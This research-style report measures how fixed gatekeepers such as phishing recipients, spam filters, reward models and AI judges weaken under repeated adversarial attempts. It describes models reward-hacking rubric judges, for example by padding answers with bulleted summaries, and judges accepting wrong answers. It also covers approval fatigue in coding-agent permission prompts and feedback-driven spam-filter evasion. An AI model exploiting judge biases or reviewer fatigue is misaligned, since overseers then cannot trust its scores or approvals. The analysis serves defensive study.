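# How Fast Fixed Human Gatekeepers Degrade Under Iterated Adversarial Optimization

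## What a fixed gatekeeper is and how its decline is measured

A fixed gatekeeper is a person, or a test standing in for people, that decides which items get through and does not change while others look for ways to pass it. Examples include email users deciding what to click, spam filters, audiences for trial advertisements, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. More recently, AI developers have used human raters, and models that imitate them, as gatekeepers whose approval serves as the score in training. In all these settings, somebody produces many items, sees which ones pass, and makes more of that kind. The technical name for this procedure is iterated adversarial optimization. It is iterated because it repeats, and adversarial because whoever runs it gains from a pass whether or not the item deserves one. Gatekeepers tend to get worse under it, but how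 fast is much less clear because the evidence is scattered across fields that use different units.

Suppose a journal reviewer recommends any manuscript that meets eight of the ten points on a fixed checklist. A writer can resubmit without limit but learns only the verdict each time. The writer submits variants of a draft, and when one passes, keeps the features it had and varies the rest. The writer doesn't need to see the checklist or intend to deceive anyone. After enough rounds, nearly every manuscript meets eight points, and the checklist may no longer separate sound work from unsound.

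The reviewer with the checklist is the gatekeeper. The writer is the searcher, meaning whoever or whatever produces items and keeps those that pass. Spammers, advertisers and training algorithms can also be searchers. Each manuscript submitted to the reviewer is one attempt. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of bad items that the gatekeeper accepts (machine-learning papers call it the false positive rate). If 20 manuscripts in 100 are unsound and the reviewer passes 8 of those 20, F is 0.40. F differs from the share of accepted items that are bad. If the reviewer also passes 72 of the 80 sound manuscripts, 80 are accepted in total, and only 8 of them, or 10%, are unsound. A gatekeeper with a high F can therefore seem reliable to someone who reads only the accepted items.

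### Decline without change

A fixed reviewer applies the same standard throughout, so "decline" is a slightly misleading word for what happens. F depends on both the gatekeeper and the stream of items, and a search changes the stream. Suppose the reviewer passes crude unsound manuscripts 10% of the time and polished ones 90% of the time. If three in eight unsound manuscripts are polished, F is 0.625 × 0.10 + 0.375 × 0.90 = 0.40. Once the writer has learned to make three in four polished, F rises to 0.70.

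"Fixed" here means that nobody retrains, replaces or re-instructs the gatekeeper during the search. Frozen software meets that condition exactly, but people meet it only roughly. A reviewer may tire and grow lenient, or may fall for one fake invoice and read the next more closely. Either change moves F for reasons unrelated to the items.

The general statement of the problem is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its spread to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

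Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, set the problem up in nearly the terms used here. A regulator has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and permits everything whose proxy value reaches some threshold. They distinguish four ways for proxy and goal to come apart:

- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so choosing high scorers also chooses lucky ones. Any inexact measure has this defect.
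- Extremal: selection pushes items into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A checklist drawn up from ordinary manuscripts may fail on manuscripts unlike any the reviewer has seen.
- Causal: an intervention raises the proxy without touching the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores and nobody learns more.
- Adversarial: another party, with aims of its own, works on the proxy in the knowledge that somebody will select by it.

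The resubmitting writer belongs under the last heading but works through the other three, and how bad the outcome can get depends on which of them is operating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the regressional case for a score that is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of each extra point of score is real quality. The score overstates the item's quality, but quality keeps rising with it. A fall in quality therefore needs some other cause, and Gao and colleagues mainly suspect the extremal kind. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the range on which a score was built but no better beyond it.

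Goodhart's law does not specify how fast a proxy fails under optimization. It also does not always hold; some formal treatments find that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are compared with extreme values of the goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the breaking point in advance. If they are right, theory alone will not give the rate of decline, so it has to be measured.

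### The human's part in four histories

Phishing simulations, spam filters, CAPTCHAs and advertisement tests supply most of the measurements from outside AI, and human judgement enters each of them differently.

In a phishing simulation, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations of fraudulent email. The staff are the gatekeepers, and because every message is fake, the share of recipients who click is the false acceptance rate. People who see advertisements are also gatekeepers, but their clicks may be mistakes or good decisions, and the advertiser's records do not show which. Advertisement tests can therefore measure how fast a search raises acceptance, but they provide much less information about false acceptance.

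A spam filter is a program that learns to reproduce the labels people give to messages, junk or wanted. A message that beats the filter may still look like obvious junk to any reader, so the history of spam is evidence about how long a fixed copy of human judgement lasts, and that copy is weaker than the judgement itself. CAPTCHAs are even less direct evidence about human judgement, because a machine checks whether a visitor can do something that people can do and programs supposedly cannot. When programs learn to pass, the test no longer separates them from people, but no person has misjudged anything.

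### Human approval as a training score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce what people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the second scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the vocabulary above, the training algorithm is the searcher and each scored answer is an attempt. RLHF is one form of approval-based oversight, which steers an AI system by whether people approve of its outputs or proposed actions.

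The second model is the reward model. It is usually a language model too, fine-tuned on answers that people have compared, and it returns a single number for any text. In the basic recipe it stays frozen during the final step, which makes it a fixed gatekeeper. It produces a score where the reviewer gives a yes or no, but a pass mark can convert the score into a yes or no. The reward model is a proxy for the raters, who are themselves a proxy for what users want. Gao and colleagues point out that the raters are an imperfect proxy too, because they may choose what only appears to match their intent. The researchers cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Overoptimization means pushing the score so far that the quality it was meant to track stops rising or falls.

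An AI judge does the same work without special training on ratings. It is a language model that receives an item with instructions and accepts, rejects or scores it. Much of its appeal is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgement costs about $1 or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. For tasks with no checkable answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, which works like the reviewer's checklist. Lambert reproduces one for a request to a museum curator, in which the judge checks whether the response names exactly five artifacts and whether it is well organized.

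*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a list is easy to exploit. Training rewards the same criteria at every step, and many of them recur across prompts. A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary satisfies the criterion "well-organized" wherever it appears, whatever the content. The paper's alternative drops a random part of the list from the score at each step, so the gatekeeper changes a little and no criterion is rewarded every time.

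*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and attributes reward hacking to training pressure that builds up on the bias. This fits a rule of thumb in Lambert that human ratings are noisy with little bias, while AI ratings have little noise and a lot of bias. A searcher can exploit a steady bias because it rewards the same trick each time, whereas noise averages out over many attempts. If the rule is right, an AI judge is easier to exploit than a person in the same number of attempts, as well as cheaper to consult.

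### Three measures of speed

The owner of a gatekeeper usually wants to know how long it will last in calendar time, for example, whether a filter will survive the year. But calendar time is the measure that generalizes worst from one setting to another, because it depends on how many searchers there are, how hard they try and how soon they learn the verdict.

Counting attempts instead of elapsed time partly solves the problem of comparing gatekeepers. A filter that one spammer probes ten times a day meets 3,650 attempts in a year. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems against a frozen AI judge, which received 64 answers at every training step. At that rate, the judge meets 3,650 attempts in about 57 steps. Attempts still differ in how much feedback they give. A spammer may learn only whether a message arrived,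 or not even that, while the training algorithm receives a numerical grade for every answer.

The third measure is how far the searcher's output has moved, regardless of time or count. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the probabilities of a model's outputs now with their probabilities at the start. It is the average, over all possible outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, with each logarithm weighted by the new probability. It is zero if the model has not changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If a model at first gives long and short answers equally often, and after training gives long ones 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

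Best-of-n sampling is a simple kind of search that draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Ten draws give 1.4 nats, a thousand give about 6 and sixty thousand give about 10, so the last sixtyfold increase adds only about four nats. Gao and colleagues chose a formula for true quality using data from up to a thousand draws, then found that it predicted the results up to sixty thousand. This is some evidence against Maier and colleagues' pessimism about prediction, at least within a single well-measured set-up.

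KL divergence, measured in nats, is a poor way to compare optimization across set-ups. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect on quality, and they warn against using it to compare different methods. A change in style unrelated to the score still increases the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and barely increase it. The measure can't be used in practice for spammers and advertisers, because nobody can write down the probability of each message they might have sent.

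### The fooled fraction

Whatever the unit of speed, there has to be a measure of how far the gatekeeper has declined. The raw rise in F is awkward, because gatekeepers start from different places. A judge that begins by accepting 40% of bad items can get worse by at most 60 points, and one that begins at 10% has 90 points to lose. Wang therefore divides the rise by the largest rise possible:

h = (F − F0) / (1 − F0)

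Here F0 is the initial false acceptance rate, F is the current rate, and h is the fooled fraction. For the reviewer above, F0 = 0.40 and F = 0.70, so h = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. In effect, half of the bad items the reviewer would once have stopped now get through. The same 30-point rise from F0 = 0.10 gives an h of only 0.33. An h of zero means no change, one means every bad item passes, and a negative value means the gatekeeper is catching more than at first.

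Computing h requires a fixed pass mark and an independent way to tell bad items from good ones. Wang set the mark before training, at the level where the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, and checked answers against the known solutions. In one false acceptance, the model being trained had to find the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It set out every step properly but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

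Onset is the point at which h first passes a set threshold. Wang used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, and required h to stay above the threshold for two successive five-step windows to exclude chance spikes. Plateau is the level at which h settles, which Wang measured over steps 101 to 150. The timing of onset does not determine the plateau, since a gatekeeper may start to fail early and then get little worse, or hold for a long time and then fail almost completely.

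A plateau below one can occur even while the searcher is still trying. In the example of the two sorts of manuscript, a writer who sends only polished unsound work brings F to 0.90 and h to about 0.83, and both stay there unless the writer discovers a third sort that the reviewer passes more often. Which onsets occur also depends on the plateau. Wang's most resistant judge levelled off at about 0.4, so an onset at 0.3 comes early in training, while an onset at 0.5 comes late or, in several runs, never.

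## How repeated attempts succeed in phishing simulations

The simplest searcher learns nothing. It keeps sending the same kind of item and waits for the gatekeeper to slip. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the probability that every attempt fails. Suppose 2% of the people who receive a fake email click on it, and a sender mails it to 100 employees. All 100 resist with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the sender gets at least one click about 87% of the time. One click may be enough, because one stolen password can let an intruder into a company's network. The employees have not become worse at judging email. The false acceptance rate is 2% for both the first and the hundredth message, so the fooled fraction stays at zero even when someone clicks.

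For a given average click rate p, differences in how careful employees are can only raise the probability that somebody clicks. Dependence between attempts can lower it, for example when one employee recognizes the fake and warns everyone else.

### Ten lures at UC San Diego Health

The fullest measurement of p comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed a 2023 simulation in which UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The emails used ten lures, or pretexts for clicking, and a click on the link counted as a failure.

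The provider assigned employees at random to five groups. In four of them, a click opened a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled the employee. The fifth group, the control, saw an ordinary error page instead.

Click rates varied widely with the lure. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice that they had to reset their Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on an announcement about vacation policy. A message about enrolling for staff benefits was similar in theme to the vacation announcement, but only 7.6% clicked on it. The formula turns these rates into the number of recipients a sender needs.

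| Lure | Share who clicked | Recipients for a 50% chance of at least one click | Recipients for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.8% | 38 | 164 |
| Document to sign | 9.6% | 7 | 30 |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 4 | 15 |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 2 | 9 |

Training made very little difference. Averaged over the ten lures, 13.8% of the control group clicked, and the rate in the trained groups was about 1.7 percentage points lower. A sender has to email five untrained recipients or six trained ones for an even chance of at least one click.

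If the control group's 13.8% is the starting rate, switching to the vacation lure raises the fooled fraction to 0.20, and training lowers it to −0.02. Choosing well among ten ready-made emails therefore helps the sender about ten times as much as the training helped the hospital. The sender needs some feedback to find out which lure works best.

The effect was weak partly because few employees looked at the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who started one and left. Interactive training may have helped them, or conscientious people may both finish training and avoid bad links. Ho and colleagues slightly favor the first explanation, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit.

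### Repeated attempts on the same person

In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. These figures don't establish that every employee has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time, although a constant 10% chance over eight independent emails would give a similar total of 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

The match is largely a coincidence. The median exercise had a 10% failure rate, but the mean over all the emails was 12.7% because a few lures were so effective. At 12.7%, about 65% of employees would click at least once if clicks were independent. The observed figure is lower because the clicks were concentrated in fewer people. About 3.5% of employees failed four or more times, roughly three times the share that independent clicks would produce.

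Quite different workforces could also produce the same 56%. If 30% of employees never click and the other 70% click on 18% of the emails they receive, the average click rate is 12.6%, and 56% of employees click at least once in eight emails, much as in the trial. But after 24 emails, only 69% of this mixed workforce would have clicked at least once, close to its maximum of 70%. If every employee instead had a constant, independent 10% chance of clicking on each email, the figure would be 92%.

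Eight emails are too few to tell which forecast is more accurate. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven simulated phishing emails and then fell for the eighth, so employees who have avoided every email so far could still fall for a later one. Some might never fall for one, however many they received.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 faculty and staff at a large research university through 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not.

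Part of that gap could arise because clicking and then seeing the training page changed how people behaved. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimated this part at 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most of the repeat clicking to those differences. The differences hardly matter to an attacker who sends one message to a long mailing list. They matter more to an attacker who needs one particular person, because that person may click often or almost never.

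### Other trials of training

Before the UC San Diego study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported a trial in which 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. If every email had the same independent chance of being clicked, about 37% of employees would have clicked at least once, so clicks were concentrated in fewer people, as they were at UC San Diego.

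Warnings substantially lowered the average in that trial. For two thirds of the participants, the company placed a notice above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious. Participants without the notice clicked on about 10% of the emails, and those with it clicked on about 3.5%. A more detailed notice listing the reasons for suspicion did no better than a short one.

Training seemed to backfire. Half of the participants were due to see a voluntary training page if they fell for an email, and this half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page made people feel falsely protected by the company's IT department.

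*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. The trial sent 4,554 employees three fake phishing emails over six weeks. One group got training after entering their credentials on a fake site. Another got no training, only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean a compulsory course. The control group did not learn that they had failed.

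Among control-group employees who fell for at least one email, 7.9% fell for all three. The figure was 0.7% for employees who received training and 1.5% for those who received only the warning email, and these two groups did not differ significantly. The warning email contained no advice on how to spot phishing, so Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly thought they had learned nothing new from the training.

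These results conflict with much earlier work. Ho and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which failure rates fell during training, but object that some had no untrained control group. Without one, the fall may only mean that the later emails were less convincing. If the San Diego hospital had sent the vacation lure first and the Outlook reset last, its failure rate would have dropped from 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

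The objection also applies to a recent favourable study. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent more than 13,000 fake emails to about 1,300 employees of a European holding company during 2024, and found that the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. Employees had to complete a short course after each failure, and the study tested whether this requirement would work where Lain's voluntary page had not.

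The training may have reduced responses to the phishing emails, but the programme covered every employee, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The success rates of individual emails also ranged from zero to 36%. Most of the staff were on leave in July and August, and Tóth and colleagues acknowledge that response rates may have been lower in those months. Lain's follow-up compared compulsory with voluntary training among employees who had failed twice and found no significant benefit from making it compulsory.

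### AI-written phishing and the price of an attempt

If the lure matters so much, a sender would want to tailor one to each recipient. That used to take a skilled person some time, but with language models it now takes little time or skill.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. Ordinary spam got 12% of its recipients to click. An email by human experts got 54%, as did an automated system that looked up each recipient online and wrote a personal message. Letting a person correct the system's work raised its rate only to 56%. With about 25 people in each group, each of these rates is uncertain by as much as 20 points either way. The trial shows that tailored messages beat generic ones, but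 it was too small to show whether the AI or the experts did better.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a field experiment in which 7,741 employees of a German university received fake emails. About 4% of recipients clicked when the message was generic, whether a person or a model had written it. The click rate was 10.0% for messages that a model had personalized from web searches, and 24.2% for messages by a senior researcher who spent five minutes reading about each of 100 recipients and two minutes writing each message.

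The human advantage is large, but it was measured against modest AI systems. Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own machines, avoided elaborate prompting, and describe their result as a lower bound. Heiding's system used stronger commercial models from 2024, which newer models have since surpassed. The university had also told its staff to expect a phishing exercise, as its administration required.

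Personalization may raise clicks by less than the near-tripling in the headline figures, though. Personalized emails could go only to staff with some public information online, whereas most of the generic emails went to staff with none. In small comparison groups of staff who did have public information, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked on the model's generic email. Compared with those groups, personalization raised clicks by perhaps half.

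More detail about the recipient did not always help either. In the German experiment, employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click. They may be warier, or the model may have used longer profiles poorly.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails containing four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each additional level. But participants grew suspicious when a detail was wrong, vague or unsuited to the channel. They knew the emails were fake, so the survey measures what makes a message plausible and cannot predict real clicks.

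AI had matched human writers earlier on generic messages sent inside an organization. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reported a trial on about 9,000 university employees, in which a model's messages were at least as effective as those written by professional communicators.

For an attacker, the success rate matters only together with the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a machine-written personalized email at about $0.03, or $0.30 per click at a 10% click rate. Their human expert needed seven minutes per email, or about 29 minutes per click, so the machine's clicks cost far less even though the human's emails were clicked more often. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

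In ordinary spam, where each attempt costs almost nothing, p can be very low. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk mail, and redirected the links in its messages to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, nearly 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, about one for every 12 million emails. Filters stopped most of the messages before anybody saw them, so this success rate is for the whole chain of defences, not human readers alone.

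The orders would still have brought in about $2,700. At three cents an email and the same success rate, each sale would have cost over $350,000. Sending more emails can make up for a tiny success rate p only if the cost per email c is even smaller.

### How repetition changes the person judging

All this arithmetic treats p as a fixed property of the recipient and the lure. With people, the repetition itself can move it.

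One reason repeated attempts succeed is that the effect of training fades. Ho and colleagues review studies in which scores on security quizzes rose after a course but returned to their old level within four or five months, or in one case within a month. In their own data, hospital employees who had taken the compulsory annual course in the past month clicked about as often as those whose last course was more than a year old. A short-lived effect would make sense if training works mainly as a reminder.

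People also miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up looking sooner.

The fooled fraction was about 0.25, though nobody had made the tools harder to see. If email works the same way, a filter that removes nearly all phishing leaves employees less able to spot the few messages that get through. Simulated phishing could then make a workforce look more alert than it normally is, because it adds fakes to the inbox.

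Permission prompts interrupt users constantly, but few of them are for something the user should reject. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention to them.

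A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, since most of the requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The same users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read some requests.

Measuring false acceptance requires inserting requests known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary prompt in each tester's session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, so the false acceptance rate was 86%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although no one was searching for requests that would get through. Measured as the fooled fraction, this decline is about 0.7, compared with 0.20 for the best San Diego lure.

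There are two reasons to discount the testers' overall block rate. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval, by default, with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because early and late prompts appeared under the same artificial conditions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

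## How spammers learn from what a filter lets through

Resending the same phishing email gives a spammer another chance to get past the filter, but a spammer who can see which messages arrived can also improve the next one. Spam filters are well suited to measuring how much this feedback speeds up the search for a message that gets through, because researchers can freeze a copy of a filter, attack it and count the attempts.

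### How a filter scores a message

A statistical spam filter learns a weight for every word from the messages that people have labelled. In the simplest kind, called naive Bayes, the weight is the natural logarithm of the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A toy filter might know four words:

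| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 20% | 2% | +2.3 |
| pills | 20% | 1% | +3.0 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.1 |
| Tuesday | 1% | 3% | −1.1 |

A filter with a threshold of 3 blocks a message containing "cheap" and "pills", which scores 5.3. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3.2, which is still too high. Adding "Tuesday" as well lowers it to 2.1, so the message gets through while still advertising cheap pills.

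The spammer can't see the weights or the total. But the version that scores 3.2 is only just over the threshold, so if adding a word gets it through, that word must have a weight of −0.2 or less. The spammer can therefore learn something about a single word's weight from whether the message is blocked or delivered, and can use that knowledge in every later message because a fixed filter's weights don't change.

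### The value of feedback

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many innocent-looking words a spammer would have to add to get past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail by mistake, then counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, which is a fooled fraction of 0.5 in this report's terms.

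Without feedback, the spammer has to guess which words help. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words that appear in spam but are far more common in ordinary English. As few as 112 of these were enough against naive Bayes, and 149 against maximum entropy.

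These two figures make guessing look easier than it is, because the spammer would have to pick the right collection of English text to draw the words from. Old Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735 words. A spammer with no feedback can't tell which list works best against the filter.

Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer who could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them, so the spammer didn't have to guess which words would help spam get through. A quick search stopped once it had found enough of these words, while a longer one looked for the words that helped most.

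| Search | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Longer search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first few thousand test messages help the spammer most. The longer search sent 16 to 20 times as many and only halved the number of words again. Whether the extra messages are worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

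The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it relied more heavily on a few words and was easier to fool with feedback. Its strongest good word provided 63% of the score reduction that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Training the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

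Lowd and Meek also let the spammer add to each message up to 100 words from a list found by either a quick search or a longer one. Naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam than before with the quick search and 87% less with the longer one. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less in both cases.

They then retrained both filters on a sample of the disguised spam, and each went back to blocking about as much spam as it had before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the old word lists and never searched the retrained filters for new words. The experiment therefore shows that retraining makes the old lists useless, but not how long a retrained filter would keep working if the spammer searched again. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

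Retraining also gives spammers a chance to influence what the filter learns. Nelson reports that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a statistical filter unusable.

### How the number of queries grows

A spammer choosing from 1,000 possible words faces 2^1000 combinations, far too many to try. Lowd and Meek (2005) prove in *Adversarial Learning* that this number of combinations does not protect a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in the message and compares the total with a threshold. The number of queries needed to evade it grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of words. If every change to the message counts equally, the search is guaranteed to find a version that passes with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

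In the proof, the spammer can evade the filter without working out its weights. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Evading a filter can be easy even when reconstructing it is very hard, because the spammer needs only one message that passes with few changes.

They tested the method on the two Hotmail filters. With a vocabulary of 23,000 words, disguising one message took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. A vocabulary 23 times as large required only 10 to 12 times as many queries. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed.

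These counts are much higher than those for the word lists because Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and because it looks for the smallest change that will disguise one particular message. It could not start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because no change it was allowed to make to the starting messages altered how the filter classified them. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually get round this by starting from different messages.

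*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Rubinstein and Huang, 2010) extends the result from linear filters to any classifier for which either the accepted or the rejected items form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. The number of queries again grows polynomially, and the searcher still doesn't have to map the boundary between the two sets.

A few thousand queries can take very little time. Scientific American's *Spam*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, reports that each hijacked computer in the Storm botnet sent an average of 152 messages a minute. At that rate, one machine could send the 3,083 test messages of the quick search in 20 minutes and 261,000 in 29 hours. The spammer would also need accounts behind the filter to see which messages arrived. Storm's operators seem to have had such accounts, since they used services such as Hotmail and Yahoo to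 adjust new campaigns until the messages passed the basic filters.

In *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues describe watching the Storm botnet from the inside for much of 2008. They found nine brief mailings that each went to less than a tenth as many addresses as any of the rest, and they believe the spammers were testing whether filters would let the messages through.

### When a disguise is worth its cost

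A spammer who can evade a filter may still choose not to, because disguising an advertisement can spoil it. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues model spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that passes, minus a penalty for every change to it. The spammer's best strategy is to find the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold, and to make them only if that penalty is less than the gain.

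The toy message above needed two extra words. Suppose each word puts off enough buyers to cost the spammer one cent. The spammer will add the words if a delivered message is worth three cents, but if it is worth only one and a half, the spammer will leave the message alone and the filter will keep blocking it. The fooled fraction can therefore level off below one even though the filter never changes, partly because some spam scores so far above the threshold that it isn't worth disguising.

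Dalvi and colleagues then let the filter anticipate the spammer's best disguise and adjust its verdicts. In their spam experiments, this filter could greatly outperform an ordinarily trained one. They assume that each side knows everything about the other, including the filter's weights and the spammer's costs. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic for the spammer, and instead model a spammer who learns about the filter by querying it. Dalvi and colleagues also mostly study one move by each side, so we can infer little from their result about what happens once the spammer starts probing the improved filter.

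### How long filters lasted in practice

Real spammers decide how hard to search, so query counts alone can't show how long a filter lasts. Spam archives give a rough idea. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) ran three years of spam through SpamAssassin, a free filter that relies heavily on hand-written rules. Each rule detects one trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", so the share of each month's messages that match it shows how popular the trick was.

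*Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, gives the totals from that study. Of 495 tricks, 236 (48%) had all but disappeared by the end and 64 (13%) had persisted. The other 195 rose and fell too much to fit either group. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on about 169,000 messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007, and classed 51% of the tricks as extinct and 31% as persistent. But their definition of extinction also covered tricks that hardly ever appeared, so some of the "extinct" tricks may never have been in use there.

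Some features of spam persist because spammers need them. Spammers can easily change a misspelling, but most advertisements need a link to the shop. Webb (2006) reports that in all but one month over three years, between 85% and 95% of archived spam contained at least one web address.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, come closest to measuring how well an unchanged filter works over time. They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. The new rules in each release matched fewer messages after the release date, except for those in the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

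Several tricks became much less common once SpamAssassin had a rule for them. Invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Other tricks became more common, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

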